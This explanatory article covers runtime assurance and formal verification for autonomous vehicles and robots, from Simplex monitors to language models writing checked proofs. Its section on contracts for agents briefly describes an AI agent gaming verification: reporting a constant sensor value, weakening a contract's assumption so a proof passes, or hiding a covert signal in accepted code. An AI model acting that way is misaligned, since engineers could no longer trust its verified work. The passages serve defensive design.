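Engineers wrote the rules that the HACMS aircraft followed, so they could state what each component was supposed to do. A self-driving car also relies on neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numbers that a computer has adjusted to fit many examples. To prove that a network detects pedestrians correctly, an engineer would need a formula that is true of exactly the images that contain a pedestrian, and nobody can write one. Even a small greyscale image of 400 by 600 pixels has 240,000 numbers, and the formula would have to be true of an image of a person half hidden by a van but not of a bus with a life-size photograph of a person on its side. Learned planning has the same problem, since no formula defines considerate driving at a busy junction.

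*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists four fatal collisions involving automated driving that have public investigation reports. In three of them, the software did not detect an obstacle in the vehicle's path, such as a truck. In the fourth, it reclassified a pedestrian and then ignored them.

Nobody can specify a good detector or planner, but engineers can often specify what the whole machine must never do. For example, the cart must never reach *m*, however its software chooses commands. Runtime assurance uses such a requirement by having a verified component monitor an unverified one during operation and override it before the machine becomes unsafe.

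### Switching while recovery is still possible

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, has three parts: an untrusted controller that performs well, a simpler, verified fallback controller, and a verified switch that decides which controller is in charge. The geofencing on the HACMS aircraft overrode other software in a similar way. The fallback can be very simple. In Auto GCAS, a system that keeps military jets from flying into the ground, it is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

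The switch has to act early enough for the fallback to work. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a set *R* of recoverable states. Every state in *R* is safe, and if the fallback takes over in *R*, the system stays in *R* from then on. Suppose the switch makes a decision every ε seconds. It can leave the untrusted controller in charge if, whatever that controller does in the meantime,

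- the system stays safe until the next decision, and
- the system is in *R* when that decision comes.

Otherwise the fallback takes over immediately. If the system starts in *R*, it is in *R* at every decision, because either the second condition holds or the fallback keeps it there. The proof doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller works, so this controller can be a neural network.

For the cart, the fallback is full braking and *R* contains the states in which *v*² ≤ 2*B*(*m* − *x*). The switch lets the untrusted controller accelerate only if the cart would still be in *R* after ε seconds, which is the same rule as for `ok`.

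If the switch has access to each proposed command, as ModelPlex's checks do, it only has to check that command's effect. Otherwise, it has to allow for the worst possible command. A common shortcut is to shrink *R* by the furthest the state could move in one time step, and to switch as soon as the system leaves the smaller set.

The guarantee also depends on the computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the fallback and the switch must both run in every control cycle. If a fault in the operating system crashes either of them, the proof no longer applies.

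Engineers don't always have to verify the fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) describes a design in which the controllers propose whole sequences of commands instead of single ones. The switch accepts a new sequence only if it can show that the sequence is safe forever, for example because it ends with the cart at rest. Otherwise it continues with the last sequence it accepted. Safety then depends only on the switch, but the switch has to compute much more while the machine is moving.

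In most designs, engineers calculate *R* in advance. If their estimate is too large, the system is unsafe, and if it is too small, the switch often interrupts the untrusted controller unnecessarily. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce these unnecessary interruptions by certifying recoverable sets for many separate ranges of conditions. During operation, the switch assembles the set that fits the current conditions, and it can choose among several fallback controllers. The team tested this on a path-following wheeled robot with an untrusted controller trained to imitate examples. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

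### When one switch forces another

A machine may have several untrusted controllers, each with its own fallback and switch. Ten switches give 1,024 combinations of controllers, and analysing the whole machine in each combination would take a lot of work. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) uses contracts instead.

The example is a small rover with no map that has to visit several targets without hitting an obstacle or running out of power. A planner chooses the next target, and a navigator steers towards it. The planner's fallback is to return to the last power station the rover passed, and the navigator's is to follow the recorded path in reverse.

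The planner has to turn back while the battery can still cover the journey. Its switch acts when the battery level is at or below

*E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃ + (1 + *e*)*F*.

*E*₁ is the most energy the rover could use before the planner's next decision, *E*₂ is the energy needed to turn round, and *E*₃ is the energy needed to retrace that last stretch. *F* is the energy the rover has used since it left the station. The factor (1 + *e*) comes from the navigator's contract, which guarantees that the return trip will use at most (1 + *e*) times as much energy as the outward trip. The planner's designers don't need to know how the navigator achieves this.

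But the navigator can guarantee it only by retracing the path. If the planner ordered a return and the navigator kept using its ordinary controller, the rover might take a long detour and run out of power. So when the planner switches, the navigator has to switch too. The navigator also still guarantees that the rover won't hit anything, because the obstacles are stationary and the rover has already travelled the path without a collision. Phan and colleagues combine the contracts into proofs of both properties for the whole rover.

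In a simulation, the rover turned back with its battery at 29.07 out of 100 and reached the station with 0.07 left, so the rule didn't turn it back much too early. But the simulation assumed perfect motion and set *e* to zero. A real rover whose wheels slip would need a larger *e*.

### Changing a command as little as possible

A Simplex switch replaces the untrusted controller completely, even if a slightly gentler command would have been safe. A control barrier function allows a smaller correction. It is a function *h* of the system's state that is zero or positive in the states where the system should stay. A command is acceptable if

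rate of change of *h* ≥ −γ*h*,

where γ (gamma) is a positive constant. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of *h* in place of γ*h*, as long as they are zero when *h* is.) When *h* is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, it has to fall more and more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. If *h* starts positive, it can therefore never become negative. The filter passes on any command that satisfies the inequality. Otherwise it looks for the acceptable command closest to the one proposed.

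The cart's margin, 2*B*(*m* − *x*) − *v*², can serve as *h*. At acceleration *a*, it changes at a rate of −2(*a* + *B*)*v*, so while the cart is moving the inequality becomes

*a* ≤ γ*h*/(2*v*) − *B*.

Suppose the cart is moving at 10 m/s, *B* is 5 m/s², γ is 5 per second, and the untrusted controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². With 15 metres left, the filter passes the command on. With 12 metres left, the limit on *a* is zero, so the cart holds its speed. With 11 metres left at that speed, it would have to brake at 2.5 m/s², and with 10 metres left it would have to brake fully. Full braking always satisfies the inequality, so the filter always has an allowed command to send. But the inequality has to hold at every moment, so a filter that acts only every ε seconds needs an extra margin.

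Jäger and colleagues describe several difficulties with more complicated machines. Finding a valid *h* for a nonlinear system with limited actuators is an open problem. The search for the closest acceptable command may take too long, or no acceptable command may exist within the actuators' limits. Near the boundary, the filter may turn on and off rapidly, which wears out the machinery. Another approach is to blend the untrusted command with the fallback's, giving the fallback more weight near danger. But the average of two safe commands can be unsafe. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the average steers into the tree.

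### Contracts for a learned sensor

All these methods assume that the system knows its own state. If a neural network estimates the distance to an obstacle from camera images, the switch or filter may act on a wrong number. A perception contract limits that error. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a function *M* that gives, for each true state *x*, a set *M*(*x*) of possible readings. It has to meet two conditions:

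- Conformance: in every environment the contract covers, the actual reading is in *M*(*x*).
- Correctness: if the controller receives any reading in *M*(*x*), the system stays within its invariant.

Engineers can prove correctness with the methods in earlier sections because it concerns only the controller and the physics, but conformance concerns the neural network and the world, so evidence for it has to come from data. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), which studies aircraft that land by camera, samples many states and environments and records the perception software's readings. It then fits a range of readings whose centre and width depend on the true state, and estimates how often new readings fall inside that range. The paper notes that real perception software is unlikely to conform perfectly.

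During operation, the machine has only a reading, not the true state, so the contract has to work in reverse. Given a reading, the inverse contract returns every state that could have produced it, and the controller acts as if the most dangerous of those states were the true one. The cart's controller allowed for its sensor's largest error in the same way. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) describes a controller that used a learned inverse contract to land a real quadcopter safely on a pad. A controller without the contract failed to do so.

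Miao and colleagues tested the idea on simulated cars that had to stay in their lane behind another vehicle. They combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. The car was safe in every scenario with perfect perception, but when two standard neural networks detected the vehicles and lanes, it left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in 45 scenarios, including all those with fog or rain. The team chose the bad weather deliberately, so these results don't show how often such cars would crash.

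They then trained another network on 5,000 pairs of readings and true states to act as the inverse contract. With this correction, 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios became safe, and the average journey took only 2.8% longer. They also proved that the correction always preserves safety if the contract conforms. But on new test data, the true state was inside the predicted set only 91.2% of the time, and the contract was violated in all 12 scenarios that remained unsafe. If violations occurred independently, a car would have only about a 40% chance of getting through ten readings without one. In practice they probably cluster in conditions like thick fog, where the contract matters most.

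### What reachability can prove about a neural network

Engineers can verify some neural networks directly. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Researchers have verified a neural controller for this problem, assuming that it receives the car's exact position and speed. The controller has two hidden layers of 16 neurons each. Reachability tools can handle this network because it is small and has only two inputs.

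Results like this one show that Bansal and colleagues go too far in calling deep neural networks "inherently" unverifiable. But they also note that verifying even simple properties of a network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Networks that process images are far larger, and a proof would also need a model of what the camera sees from every position in all lighting. *VISION-SLS* (2026) describes image-based learned policies as difficult to certify, and says model-based methods with guarantees mostly either work only for linear systems with few variables or keep estimation and control separate.

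*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the perception network with a statistical limit on its error. In the basic method, called conformal prediction, engineers might record 1,500 runs, note the largest error in each, and sort them from smallest to largest. The largest error in a new run under the same conditions is equally likely to fall at any place in the list, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no greater than the 1,426th error, which becomes the limit. Geng and colleagues calculate separate limits for different regions, since the network may be accurate on a straight but inaccurate near a corner. A reachability tool then computes where the machine could go if the error stays within these limits.

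They tried this on Mountain Car with camera images and on a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car that senses the walls with a laser. For each they collected 4,000 runs and set a target of 95%. In their best result for the racing car, the limits held in 97.5% of test runs. The analysis showed that the car would stay at least 20.95 centimetres from the walls whenever the limits held. The best earlier method reached 19.99 centimetres. The analysis took 212.5 hours for five seconds of driving, and a more detailed version took 336 hours without improving the distance. The model also assumes that the tyres never slip.

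A 95% guarantee is useful for comparing designs but weak for a machine that people rely on, because the error may exceed the limit in one run out of twenty. The proof does not cover what happens in those runs, though not all of them would end in a crash.

### Safeguarded AI

The £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to extend this approach to AI systems much more capable than a car's controller. The original plan, from early 2024, was to put a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI and the world. People and AI would build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of acceptable outcomes, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The AI would then have to prove that its proposed controller or plan meets the specification in that model. A small, trusted program would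 check the proof, so nobody would need to trust the AI that found it.

ARIA has since cancelled its plan to develop specialised AI because general models were improving faster than expected, as David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it also dropped a planned second round of cyber-physical projects and shifted its main focus to cybersecurity, although the first round continues. One reason was that developers had made powerful AI openly available, whereas the plan had allowed for the possibility that they wouldn't.

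The programme's new director, Nora Ammann, published a revised thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she says timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which is due to end in 2027, has moved £18 million into open-source tools that AI agents can use to build models and proofs. Cyber-physical systems remain a longer-term aim, including systems in which engineers certify a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together, as in Simplex. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists rolling funding for cybersecurity as open and many of the mathematical theory projects as still active.

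Critics of the gatekeeper plan object mainly to the world model. Engineers have good equations for a cart, but nobody has comparable ones for how people will respond to a new policy or a body to a new drug. A capable AI might also find a plan that looks harmless only because the model is wrong. Supporters reply that the model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen, as long as the actual outcome is among the possibilities it includes, and that monitors can detect when observations stop fitting the model. This reply is convincing for machines that can stop safely when a monitor detects a mismatch, but much less so for a decision whose harm appears years later.

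Ammann acknowledges some related problems. As AI produces more of the proofs, people must rely more on the specifications and assumptions, which they still need to check themselves. Anyone who receives a proof also needs a reason to believe that it describes the actual system. How much AI can help depends partly on how reliable and well aligned it is, even if nobody trusts it blindly.

### When the monitor has to see

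A monitor can sometimes avoid learned perception altogether. Bansal and colleagues observe that a car doesn't need to know what an obstacle is to avoid it. Their monitor uses a conventional geometric program that separates laser reflections off the ground from those off objects above it. They analysed this step to work out how tall an object must be for the program to detect it at a given distance. If the program finds something in the car's path that the car's neural network missed, the monitor brakes.

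The car must be slow enough to stop within the detection distance *D*. With a computing delay of *L* seconds and a deceleration of *B*, the condition is

*vL* + *v*²/2*B* ≤ *D*.

For the back of an ordinary car in their simulation, this gave a speed limit of 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h. The team ran 2,400 simulations and hid the obstacle from the rest of the software in a third of them. Below the speed limit, those runs had the same outcomes as runs in which the car braked from the start. Above it, they had more collisions.

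They also tested the geometric program on real laser data from 16 clear-weather scenes, which contained 7,565 instances of obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic check confirmed that the program had detected 7,402 of them. The team inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the program had missed none. In 153 cases the human-made label was inaccurate, and in 10 the program had split one vehicle into two objects.

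The guarantee covers only obstacles that are above a minimum height and either stationary or moving away, and fog shortens the laser's range. The monitor also can't determine whether hitting a deer is better than swerving into another car, so it stops intervening once the neural network has detected the deer, even if a collision follows.

Other dangers are harder to detect by geometry. A monitor that prevents a car from running a red light has to find the right light in a camera image. A monitor that slows the car for a child about to step off the kerb has to recognise the child and predict what the child will do. Such monitors would probably need neural networks of their own, and a proof about the switch would then depend on a perception contract that engineers can support only with samples. Nobody can yet guarantee that such a monitor will intervene in time in conditions unlike those in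 its data.

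## Can language models write the code, the contracts and the proofs?

Nearly every method so far needs a person to supply something difficult, such as a braking rule, an invariant, a contract or a proof. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write all of these. But they make mistakes, and nobody can verify a language model, just as nobody can verify a pedestrian detector. Engineers therefore put the model in a loop with a checker. The model proposes a candidate, the checker accepts it or returns a counterexample, and if there is a counterexample, the model tries to repair the candidate.

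Suppose a language model has to write the rule for when the cart may accelerate. As before, the cart accelerates at 2 m/s², brakes at 5 m/s² and receives a command every 0.1 seconds. The model first proposes *v*² ≤ 2*B*(*m* − *x*). The checker finds that this lets a cart moving at 10 m/s accelerate with 10 metres left, when it needs 11.414. The model then accounts for the delay and proposes *v*² ≤ 2*B*(*m* − *x* − *v*ε). The checker finds that this still lets the cart accelerate with only 11 metres left. The model then allows for the speed and distance that the cart gains while accelerating, and arrives at the rule that a person derived earlier.

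The synthesis section's search for a safe distance worked the same way, but its proposer could only change the numbers in a fixed rule. A language model can also change the form of the rule, and it can use information about braking from its training to suggest why the rule failed on a counterexample.

### Why nobody has to trust the proposer

A checker's result depends on the candidate and the specification, not on who wrote the candidate. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses of language models. If the model writes nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again, so a bad model wastes time and money but can't get a false theorem accepted.

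This holds only if the checker is sound, meaning it never accepts a wrong candidate, and if the model can't alter the checker or the specification. The specification also has to rule out useless answers. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) set their model checker to reject any design that could get stuck. This guards against a model that "cheats" by writing a controller with no next step, which has no infinite runs and therefore no run that violates the formulas.

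An accepted program can still do anything the specification doesn't rule out, so a malicious model could write one that brakes the cart in a way that reveals its cargo.

### Solving the competition problems

The strongest results for this loop in reactive synthesis come from *Natural Synthesis*, which used the 1,586 problems from the 2025 synthesis competition. One problem is to build a detector that watches 27 clients and may raise its output only after every client has reported finishing since the output was last raised. A game that tracks every combination of finished clients has 2²⁷ positions, or about 134 million. The published solution is a short program in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. It keeps one bit per client, sets the bit when that client finishes, and clears all the bits once every one is set.

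The method has the language model write Verilog because a short program leaves it more room to reason than a long list of logic gates. If the model concludes that no controller can meet the specification, it writes a strategy for the environment instead. The model checker can verify this strategy too, so claims of impossibility are also checked.

| Proposer | First attempt | After one repair | After two repairs |
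|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |

Even before it saw any counterexamples, GPT-5.5 solved more problems than the best dedicated tool, ltlsynt, which solved 1,297. Most of GPT-5.5's success therefore came from its own reasoning, and with reasoning switched off it solved only 123. Gemini depended much more on using counterexamples to repair its answers.

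The problems are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training, although the experimenters removed names and comments. The solutions are still correct, because the model checker verified each one, but the score is a less reliable guide to how the models would do on a new problem. The dedicated tools have also improved since the competition, as SemML 2.0 shows.

Egolf and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion in the same year. They used 433 of these problems, all known to have a solution. GPT-5 solved 229, while ltlsynt produced solutions for 396 and was far faster, at 4.6 seconds on average against 107. (*Natural Synthesis* lists the GPT-5 result as 229 out of 1,586, which makes it look worse than it was.)

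The difference comes largely from how Egolf and colleagues used the model. They wanted to know what a language model could do alone, so they gave GPT-5 one attempt per problem, a medium reasoning setting, no counterexamples and a limit of 16,384 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). It ran out of tokens on 72 problems. The output format also mattered. When they asked for a circuit in the competition's low-level format, GPT-5 solved only 150 problems, and 145 of its answers contained syntax errors. GPT-5.5 is also a newer model, and neither study separates that effect from the others.

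### Designs for any number of clients

Engineers would often prefer one design that works for any number of clients. No algorithm can solve this problem in general, or even check every proposed solution. *Natural Synthesis* tested language models on 57 families of specifications. For each family, the language model wrote one program that took the number of clients as a parameter, and the model checker checked it at a range of sizes, up to the largest in the competition. On average, GPT-5.5 succeeded on about 36 families and Gemini on about 38.

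These successes are weaker than the others because each proof covers only one size. Suppose an arbiter uses a four-bit number to record whose turn it is. Every check with up to 16 clients will pass, but with 17, one client never gets a turn. A single proof covering every size would need an argument like induction, which a language model could try to write for a proof assistant to check.

### An assistant for aircraft engineers

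Competition problems are stated as formulas, but engineers usually start with requirements in English. INSPECTA's assistant turns these into GUMBO contracts, then writes code to meet them. Tahat and colleagues first tried Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, without any help. It worked for over 33 minutes and read about 19 million tokens, but couldn't finish a single block of GUMBO. GUMBO is rare, so Codex had probably seen little of it in training. It also kept using AADL when the task required SysML v2.

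The team then gave the agent stored rules, which they call meta-rules. One is to turn a requirement of the form "if this condition holds, the output shall be that value" into a case with the condition as its assumption and the value as its guarantee. Another is for requirements that depend on an earlier command. For example, when the incubator's temperature is within the desired range, the heater's setting "shall not be changed". A condition on the current temperature alone can't express that, so the rule is to add a variable that stores the previous command.

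To make a rule, the team starts with one requirement and a verified contract for it. The agent extracts a general pattern and tries it on a small sample of other requirements. If enough of the resulting contracts pass the verifier within a fixed budget, the team keeps the rule. Otherwise a person helps refine it.

With these rules, the agent completed all the incubator tasks. The requirements came from 37 pages of a 147-page document. In a separate experiment on the application code, the agent repaired about 17 type errors and passed every verification check in under 20 minutes.

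This result is promising, but the test was narrow, because the rules came from the incubator example and the team then measured them on the same example. The demonstration videos with the rules also use a newer version of the model than the videos without them, so the rules may not explain all of the improvement. And because the agent wrote both the contracts and the code, a successful check shows that the two agree with each other, but not that either matches the handbook.

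### Contracts as instructions for an agent

A contract is a convenient way to hand work to an AI agent. The agent doesn't need to understand the whole machine, and the engineer doesn't need to read the agent's code, if a checker can check that code against the contract. The quotient can supply the contract for a missing part.

But an agent may satisfy a contract in ways that no human supplier would consider, because a supplier also understands requirements that the contract leaves unstated. The cart's sensor has to guarantee *d* ≥ *r* − 1, where *d* is the true distance to the obstacle and *r* is the reported one. An agent could write sensor software that always reports zero. The guarantee would hold, since *d* is never negative, and the controller would always brake, since zero is less than 12 metres. The cart would be safe but would never move. Adding the guarantee *r* ≥ *d* − 0.5, which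 the real sensor also meets, rules out such software.

An agent may also change the contract. Suppose it writes a controller that brakes when the reported distance falls to 11 metres. The proof fails, because the obstacle may be only 10 metres away and the cart needs 11 to stop. The agent could fix the controller, but it could also make the proof succeed by changing the controller's assumption to *d* ≥ *r*.

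Checking the components' contracts against each other catches this change. The sensor guarantees only *d* ≥ *r* − 1, so a tool like AGREE would report that nothing satisfies the new assumption. INSPECTA's assistant runs a check of this kind, which found mismatched assumptions between components in the contracts the agent had written. No such check protects the contract for the whole cart. If an agent adds the assumption that the cart never exceeds 5 m/s, every proof below that contract may still pass. Engineers should therefore keep the top-level contract where the agent can't edit it, and treat any proposal to change it as a design decision.

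### Proofs for 123 libraries

Language models have proved far more about ordinary software than about physical machines. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. These libraries read images, documents and network messages, so attackers often target them.

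The project avoided translating English by starting from existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests open-source code by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test already contains a simple specification: the program should never crash. Claude's task was to prove that the program meets this specification for every permitted input, instead of testing only some inputs.

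EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for 239 tests and all inputs under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The proofs assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of the Linux operating system.

The proofs are too long for anyone to read. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program with 18,000 machine instructions, or more than 30 lines per instruction. It puts the total at about 180 million lines, although Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, says a billion. The proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) checks the proofs, so people need to read only the specifications and the model of the computer.

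Trying to prove that a program never crashes also reveals inputs that crash it. According to OpenNET, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, which reads XML files.

A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. A decompression library, for example, could return the wrong file every time. In one case the project went further and proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for its compressed format, but vehicles rarely have standards that precise.

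Working on compiled code protects against errors that a proof about source code would miss. A post on kirancodes.me describes fuzzing a version of zlib that had been proved correct in Lean, another proof assistant. The fuzzing found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), on jmason.ie, reports that 105 million test runs exposed no memory errors in the application code and that both bugs were outside the proofs.

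The choice of processor limits how far the 123 proofs apply, since most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm chips and with a different version of the C library, glibc. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an attempt to close this gap with language models and expert guidance. The x86 code is much harder to verify. The function that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the version that glibc selected for the team's processor.

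About six weeks after starting, the team published a proof covering a complete x86 program, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. The proof assumes one specific processor, a single thread and that memory requests to the kernel never fail. It does not rule out a crash during glibc's start-up, before the program's own code begins. With the same guarantee, the cart's controller would either work as specified or never start, which is acceptable only if the brakes engage without it.

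### Verified Rust

A model has more freedom with new software because it can write the code in a form that is easy to verify. Rust is a popular choice because its compiler prevents most memory errors, so the verifier mainly has to check what the program does. As part of Anthropic's project, the model used Rust to write an interpreter for part of Python and checked it with Verus, the verifier that INSPECTA uses.

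When a Rust program replaces an older one, the old program can act as the specification. The company Runtime Verification rewrote C code from the Linux kernel in Rust, then used a fuzzer to compare the two versions and found that they computed different sizes for an image buffer. The C code multiplies the bits per pixel by the width and height in a 32-bit signed integer, which overflows for large images. At 32 bits per pixel, an image of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels needs 3.2 billion bits, and the result wraps round to a negative number.

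Linux compiles its code with an option that makes this wrapping well defined. The company had compiled its test version of the C code without that option, so the compiler treated the calculation differently. Adding the option removed the disagreement. Even with a working program as the specification, the company had to establish which compiled version of it to match.

### From English to a specification

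For most new machines, no test or older program defines what the whole system should do, so someone has to translate English requirements into formulas. The English is often ambiguous. "The cart shall brake when an obstacle is near" could mean G(*near* → *brake*), which allows the cart to brake all the time, or G(*near* ↔ *brake*), which forbids braking when no obstacle is near, even at a red light. Both are reasonable translations, and a model checker can't determine which one the engineer meant.

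*Natural Synthesis* measured how often a model gets this right. People wrote English descriptions of the 57 families, each with the number of clients set to the largest value in the competition, and Gemini 3.1 Pro translated them into temporal logic. The experimenters then compared each translation with the original formula. Averaged over three runs, the results were as follows:

| Result of the translation | Average number out of 57 |
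|---|---|
| Still had syntax errors after three attempts | 12.7 |
| Proved equivalent to the original | 9.3 |
| Proved different from the original | 8.7 |
| Comparison ran out of time | 26.3 |

Where the comparison gave a result, nearly half the translations had a different meaning. Some of those may be acceptable readings of an ambiguous description. But repairing syntax made some translations worse, because the model lost part of the meaning in producing a formula that the tool would accept.

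Gemini then wrote designs from its own translations. On average, 33.7 of the 57 passed a check against those translations, but only 25.7 also passed against the original formulas, which people had written. So about a quarter of the designs that an engineer would have seen pass had no proof against the original formula. Some of those proofs may be missing because the checker ran out of time.

Results on small programs look better. ScienceToStartup summarises an evaluation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on CLEVER, a set of verification problems in Lean. Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems. The benchmark's own scoring, which relies on a proof that two specifications are equivalent, accepted 81.3% on the part of the benchmark that was free of errors. The gap partly reflects how hard it is to decide whether a specification is right, even with a reference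 answer.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck because proofs have become easier to produce. They discuss an experiment in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, used a couple of short prompts to have a model formalise some of Anthropic's software. The model produced 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that such a run doesn't show that the code is correct. A model that writes its own specification may describe what the code already does, including its mistakes.

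Some checks can catch a bad specification without a perfect one to compare it with. An engineer can use a tool to check whether the assumptions can all be true at once, since any design satisfies a contract with impossible assumptions. The engineer can also break the controller on purpose. If a cart that never brakes still passes, the specification is too weak. A third check is to have one model write a design directly from the English while a second writes the formulas, and to investigate any disagreement. In *Natural Synthesis*, designs that Gemini wrote directly from the English did about as well against the original formulas as designs written from its translations. But two models can make the same mistake in interpreting a sentence, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than a careful reading by someone who knows the machine.

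### Proofs about motion

Almost all these results concern software or digital circuits. There is much less evidence that language models can do the same for physical motion, although the loop should in principle suit it. Invariants are hard to find but often much easier to check, so it makes sense to have an untrusted model propose them.

One difficulty is that counterexamples are harder to interpret. Suppose a model proposes *x* ≤ *m* as the cart's invariant. This is too weak because it ignores speed, so the checker returns a counterexample in which the cart is just short of the obstacle at full speed. A cart with the correct braking rule never reaches that state, but the counterexample looks the same as one for a dangerous controller. If the controller is already correct, the model should strengthen the invariant rather than make the controller more cautious.

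The checker may also give no useful answer. With many variables and nonlinear equations, the arithmetic can take too long to finish, and the model then gets no indication of whether its proposal was false, or true but badly expressed. Software proofs can have the same problem, but a programmer can often rewrite the code to make it easier to verify, while an engineer has much less freedom to change a drone's aerodynamics.

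The hardest mistakes to catch are in the model of the plant. If a language model writes that the cart brakes at 5 m/s² and the real figure on a wet track is 3 m/s², the proof assistant can't return this as a counterexample, so someone has to measure the brakes.

For a delivery drone, a language model can already draft a hybrid program, a specification and an invariant, and a proof assistant can use the invariant to check whether the program meets the specification. But nobody can yet reliably establish that the program describes the real drone and that the specification matches what the drone's operators and the people below it need.

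## How can a system fail when every part has been proved correct?

If a machine does what its safety proof rules out, and the proof checker is sound, at least one of the proof's premises was false. For the cart, the premises fall into four groups:

| Premise | What the cart's proof assumes | How it can be false |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Stopping before *m* is what people want | Someone is standing in front of *m* |
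| Physical model | The brakes slow the cart at *B* or more | The track is wet |
| Hardware and timing | A command arrives at least every ε seconds | Another program keeps the processor busy |
| Tools and interfaces | The compiler preserves the program, and the driver delivers what the sensor measured | The compiler has a bug, or the driver delivers half a message |

### An aircraft that had not landed

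On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people aboard ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and a passenger died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) explains how the aircraft's systems determined when it could brake.

Besides its wheel brakes, the A320 had ground spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway, and thrust reversers, which turn the engines' thrust forwards. Using either at the wrong moment in flight could cause a crash, so the software first had to establish that the aircraft was on the ground. In simplified form, its rule was:

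```
spoilers:   both main shock absorbers compressed,
            or both main wheels turning faster than 72 knots
reversers:  both main shock absorbers compressed
```

A shock absorber compressed only under a load of at least 6,300 kilograms. The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, so they approached about 20 knots faster than usual. They also banked right to counter a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, but the wings were still carrying much of the weight, and the left shock absorber did not compress for another nine seconds. The pilot tried to brake during that time, but nothing happened. The crew could not override the rule for the spoilers and reversers.

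When the left side registered contact, 1,275 metres of runway remained. The spoilers and reversers then started to work, and the wheel brakes followed about four seconds later. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots. At its average deceleration, it needed about 310 more metres to stop. It had travelled 755 metres between first touching down and registering contact on the left side.

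The investigators found that the aircraft was serviceable. A proof that the software followed its rule would have succeeded, and the accident would still have happened. The rule was designed to ensure that the spoilers extend only when the aircraft is on the ground. A safe landing also requires the spoilers to extend promptly once the aircraft is on the ground, and the rule didn't guarantee that for an aircraft that landed on one side first. With a looser rule that required only one compressed shock absorber, the spoilers would have extended sooner in Warsaw, but they might also have extended during a bounce.

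The rule was only part of the problem. The investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident and said the aircraft's design had affected those decisions. The tailwind was well above the aircraft's 10-knot limit, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing. The investigators recommended that Airbus study an emergency override.

### Wet ground and missing variables

On dry ground, the cart needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s. If wet ground halves its braking rate to 2.5 m/s², it needs 20 metres. The minimum distance from the obstacle at which it may still accelerate rises from 11.414 metres to about 21.8. A cart that still uses the dry figure may not brake until it is 10 metres from the obstacle, and it would then hit it at about 7 m/s.

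*B* should be the weakest braking the cart will ever have, not the average, because brakes that are stronger than the model assumes do no harm here. But a cart designed for ice will stop needlessly far from obstacles on a dry day.

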